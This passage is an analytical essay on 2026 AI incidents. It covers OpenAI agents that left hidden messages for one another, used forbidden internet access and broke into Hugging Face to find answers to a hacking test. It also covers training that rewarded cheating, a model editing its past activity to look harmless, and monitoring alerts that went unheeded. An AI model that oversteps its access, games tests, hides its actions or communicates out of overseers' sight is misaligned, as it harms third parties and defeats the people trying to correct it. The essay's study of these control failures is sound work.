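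The warning signs at OpenAI were clearer, and the company was slower to act on them. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but in May they started leaving messages for one another in shared software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team saw this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same activity, and staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team repaired the software after an outage and erased the messages without realizing what they meant. Within days, the agents found another way to communicate.

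*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, looking for answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents communicating. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. It later found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

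Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating during training. That finding is evidence against Ball's hope that the market will produce well-aligned models by default, although he could answer that muddling through means finding and fixing such mistakes.

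People on both sides found support for their views in the incident. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told Axios it proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender needs broad access to AI. His company had a reason to say so, since it had turned to a Chinese open model because of limitations on frontier models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it might need to slow its work on capabilities to keep its safeguards ahead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Charbel Raphael wrote that the world is not short of warning shots, and argued for a slowdown that countries agree on and verify.

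The decentralizers are right that outsiders did well. A volunteer's refusal stopped the worst of the Mythos attempts, and Hugging Face detected and ended its own break-in before OpenAI knew about it. But outsiders could only defend themselves. They couldn't stop the training that had encouraged the behavior, and Hugging Face couldn't tell where the attack came from. Raphael's side is right that noticing a problem was not enough, because the OpenAI staff who saw the signs in May did not get the agents stopped. But the slowdown he prefers might not have fixed that, since a company that develops AI more slowly can still ignore alerts.

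Both incidents were survivable partly because the agents were only trying to pass tests and left plenty of evidence behind. Most warnings come from systems that are bad at hiding, so a long run of warnings followed by successful repairs is little evidence that a system that hides well could be corrected. Mythos 5 had already begun to hide its actions. When somebody publicly challenged its malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

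In its incident report, UK AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. The same uncertainty would make good results hard to interpret, because a newer model that attacked less often in such a test would be reassuring only if it behaved just as well when it didn't suspect it was being tested.
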